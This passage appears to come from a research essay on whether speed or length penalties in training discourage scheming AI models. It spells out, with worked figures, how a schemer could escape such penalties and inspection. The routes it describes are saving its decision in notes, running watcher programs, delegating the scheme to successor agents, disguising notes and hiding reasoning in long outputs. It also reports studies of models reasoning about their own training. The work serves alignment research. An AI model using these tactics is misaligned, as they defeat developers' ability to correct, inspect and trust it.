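The fast deceptive model is slightly slower and slightly more complex than the fast honest one, so a preference for speed and simplicity would never favour it. Whether outer training favours the fast honest model or the simple deceptive one depends on how it weighs speed against simplicity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the honest model takes 200 more bits to describe and the deceptive one takes 500 more steps per episode. Outer training then favours the honest model if its penalty for one extra bit is less than its penalty for 2.5 extra steps.

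Shavit expects storing a fact to be better than searching for it under most reasonable weightings of speed against simplicity, because a search has to consider several wrong answers before it finds the right one. Chess programs offer some support. Programmers keep finding better rules for guiding the search, and making up for a few years of these improvements takes an exponential increase in computing power. But Shavit calls this intuition vague and asks for other people's estimates. Hubinger doubts that anyone can know in advance whether the honest model's speed outweighs its extra complexity.

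The ranking leaves out some ways a model could become deceptive. A model might pick up the wrong goal early in training, before it understands that it is being trained, and protect that goal once it does understand. Shavit sets this case aside because it depends on the order in which the model learns things, whereas the ranking compares finished models. One reader raised another case, in which developers train an agent to guard diamonds and judge its work through cameras. If the agent learns to fool the cameras, the deception earns reward, so a speed penalty gives little reassurance. Shavit agreed that the argument doesn't cover this case. Such an agent isn't necessarily a schemer, since it may not be hiding a further goal.

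### Why Colognese penalizes the average

*Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* makes a more general case against deceptive models. Colognese defines misbehaviour as computation that a model uses on things like planning a takeover, checking whether training is over, or "goofing off on the job", excluding anything that helps its score. By definition, misbehaviour during training increases the average computation, so an average-case penalty favours an otherwise identical model that does nothing at those moments.

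A penalty on worst-case runtime may not disfavor scheming, because a schemer can think about its situation when the input is easy and concentrate on the task when the task is hard.

The argument works only if training can find the otherwise identical honest model. Colognese thinks it usually can, but accepts that the fastest model might still be deceptive if it contains a search that considers too few kinds of solution, as in Hubinger's proof about minimal circuits.

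A schemer might also make a task seem to need more computation than it does. Colognese considers networks that can answer from an early layer and incur a larger penalty the later they answer. An already deceptive network could hold back a key detail until the late layers, so that its early answers were bad and training had to allow it more time.

Average runtime also depends on how often the schemer thinks. Fifty extra steps on every input add 50 to the average, but on one input in 1,000 they add only 0.05. So an average-case penalty is much better at discouraging reasoning that a schemer has to repeat than reasoning it can do once and reuse.

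### A thousand episodes

Suppose an honest model takes 10,000 steps per episode on its task, or ten million over 1,000 episodes. A schemer takes another 60 steps to decide that it should do well in training and 40 to check whether it could safely act. It can save its decision in a note that takes 20 steps to write and five to read. It can also write a program or an instruction to another agent in 40 steps.

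| How the schemer works | First episode | Each later episode | Total over 1,000 episodes | Increase in runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides and checks in every episode | 100 | 100 | 100,000 | 1% |
| Reads its decision from a note, but still checks | 120 | 45 | 45,075 | 0.45% |
| Reads its decision from a note, and a program does the checks | 120 | 5 | 5,115 | 0.05% |
| Leaves all later scheming to a successor agent | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.001% |

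A note saves only a little over half the steps if the model still has to check whether it can safely act. As Carlsmith also notes, the conclusion that it should do well in training stays the same from one episode to the next, but whether it can safely act may change. To avoid repeating the checks, the model needs something that runs by itself, such as a program that watches for an opportunity and alerts the model only when it finds one. The penalty then counts the steps the model takes to write the program, but not the steps the program takes to watch.

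To help, the note must also be quicker to read than the decision is to reach. If the decision takes ten steps, which is Carlsmith's figure, a note that took 15 steps to read would make the schemer slower. If scheming is as easy as some people expect, writing down the decision would save little time. Writing down long plans and the results of difficult checks would save much more.

In the last row, the successor carries on the scheme, but the original model still has to do well in training. Without a note, it has to reason its way to doing well again in every episode, so the first row applies to that part of the work. The total of 100 steps therefore applies only to a model that would behave well anyway, perhaps out of habit. That model may no longer be scheming by then, and the developer's problem is the successor.

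These figures assume that the agent keeps its files between episodes, which developers can prevent, and that the penalty doesn't cover the program or the successor. If the penalty counted the program's 40 steps of checking in each episode at the full rate, the third row would total 45,115 steps, almost the same as the second.

Storing the decision in a file also protects it from training in a way that storing it in the parameters doesn't. Carlsmith points out that if the parameters come to hold the conclusion "do well in training", gradient descent might keep that conclusion, which improves the score, and remove the goal that led to it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a related argument. A schemer needs some computation that makes it stop doing what training favours once this no longer serves its long-term goal. That computation might atrophy if the model never uses it during training,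 leaving a model that seeks only what training favours. Gradient descent can't change the contents of a file, though it can make the model less likely to read the file or act on it.

### The first note

Exporting a scheme doesn't explain where it comes from, because before the model writes the note, it must already have a goal of its own, see that training threatens that goal, and think the note worth writing. The penalty counts all of this reasoning in the first episode, where the schemers that write notes take 120 extra steps and the one that reasons afresh each time takes 100. If training scores every episode separately, the additional 20 steps slightly discourage writing the note. The penalty can therefore still keep scheming from arising, even if it does little about a scheme that a model has already saved.

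On the other hand, a penalty may give an existing schemer a reason to write information out for later. Shavit thinks a deceptive model that arose for some other reason would know that training that favors speed might remove its goal. It would then have to protect the goal by other means, such as storing information outside itself where it could find it later. One successful attempt might be enough, because the model could read the same note in every later episode.

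### Reading what the model writes

Developers can read a note that a model writes, but they can't yet reliably read ten steps of reasoning inside a forward pass. A file with instructions for an agent to behave well until nobody is checking would be very strong evidence of scheming. Developers can also delete the file and see whether the agent's behaviour changes, or run an exported program on test inputs. A schemer that exports its reasoning to avoid the runtime penalty is therefore easier to catch than one that reasons silently.

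The schemer could disguise the note, but a disguise also takes computation. In the example, reading the decision saves 55 steps per episode. If decoding a disguised note took more than 55 steps, the schemer would do better to work out its decision again each time. Inspection therefore makes the runtime penalty more effective even if inspectors miss some notes, as long as they are good enough to force the schemer to use an elaborate disguise.

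But inspection is far from reliable. Yuan and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to read another model's reasoning about a dilemma, cut off before it revealed its choice, and predict what the model would recommend. The predictions were about 97% accurate when the model went on to recommend honesty, but only about 53% accurate, roughly chance, when the model recommended deception. Much of the reasoning read like a balanced list of pros and cons. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data written by a model can also pass screening and still make another model misaligned.

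A successor agent may be even harder to inspect. If the model only writes instructions for an existing agent, a developer can read them. But if it trains a new agent, most of what determines that agent's behavior is in its parameters, and reading the training script or running a short test may not show how it will behave later.

### Differences too small for training to notice

This matters only if training is sensitive to such small differences. Carlsmith thinks the speed disadvantage of scheming probably outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, but that both could easily be too small to affect which model training produces. How much written reasoning a model is allowed, or how early the developers stop training, could matter more than 0.1% of its computation. Carlsmith calls training's insensitivity to small differences "slack".

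Reasoning models have had room to write far more tokens than a problem needs. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B wrote more than 10,000 tokens to answer "What is 2 + 3?". A schemer could hide a lot of planning in an answer that long, at least from a length penalty. The paper's method penalizes extra tokens heavily on easy problems and lightly on hard ones, so a schemer would still have most of that room on hard problems.

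Some penalties ignore small differences by design. The one in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares several attempts at the same problem and takes the median length of the correct ones as its target. An attempt of length L incurs

penalty = λ × (L − target) / target

if it is longer than the target, and nothing otherwise. Ten tokens of scheming in a 9,000-token answer therefore go unpenalized if the target is 10,000. If every attempt contains the same ten tokens, the target rises by ten as well, and the penalty hardly changes. A penalty like this can favour honest attempts only if some of the attempts are honest.

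Random variation in length makes the comparison harder. Suppose the lengths of a model's attempts have a standard deviation of about 2,000 tokens, and scheming adds 100. With 800 attempts that involve scheming and 800 that don't, the difference between the two averages would be about as large as its typical random error. If a note and a program cut the extra reasoning to five tokens, reaching that point would take 320,000 attempts of each kind. Exporting can therefore shrink a difference that might affect training to one that probably won't.

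But gradient descent doesn't have to detect a difference in the way a statistician would. A weak push can add up if it always goes in the same direction. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population. For a trait that anyone can recognise from the output itself, such as a written check for whether training is over, the equation is

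change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is 1 for outputs with the trait and 0 for the rest, ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies an output's probability, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when outputs with the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose half of a model's outputs contain the check, and each training step makes those outputs 0.1% less likely relative to the others. Their share falls by only 0.025 percentage points in the first step, but after about 700 steps it is a third.

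If only one output in 10,000 contains the check, the first step lowers that share by about a ten-millionth. The penalty acts slowly on rare behaviour, and a schemer that has moved its reasoning into a file may show very little of that reasoning in its outputs.

The covariance also includes every other reason why outputs with the trait gain or lose probability. Soubki and colleagues showed this by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the tests when the suggestions had been right at least half the time during training, but not when they had been right 25% of the time or less. Outputs that followed the suggestions were often correct, so they were often rewarded.

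Strategic reasoning could spread in the same way if it tends to appear in careful answers that score well. A slightly higher rate of correct answers would easily outweigh the penalty on ten extra tokens. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report that the model sometimes reasons, unprompted, about how its actions will affect its training. Their best guess is that this habit developed from reasoning about rewards and how to get them during reinforcement learning. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it attributed to its developers, but a schemer would need the same kind of reasoning.

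OpenAI likewise observed elaborate reasoning about tests and training at the end of reinforcement learning aimed at improving a model's capabilities. Training had not removed this reasoning, even though it used extra tokens. Neither finding shows what a stronger length penalty would do, and some of the reasoning may have raised the model's score by helping it guess what the grader would reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for working out which training pressures make a trait more common, but notes that the subject still relies mostly on qualitative arguments. If the sceptics are right about the noise, the penalty won't select against a schemer that takes ten extra steps, wherever it does its reasoning, and exporting makes little difference to whether scheming arises. Exporting matters more for a schemer that needs thousands of steps, for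 example to get past good monitoring, because a penalty could plausibly select against that much reasoning if the model had to repeat it in every episode.
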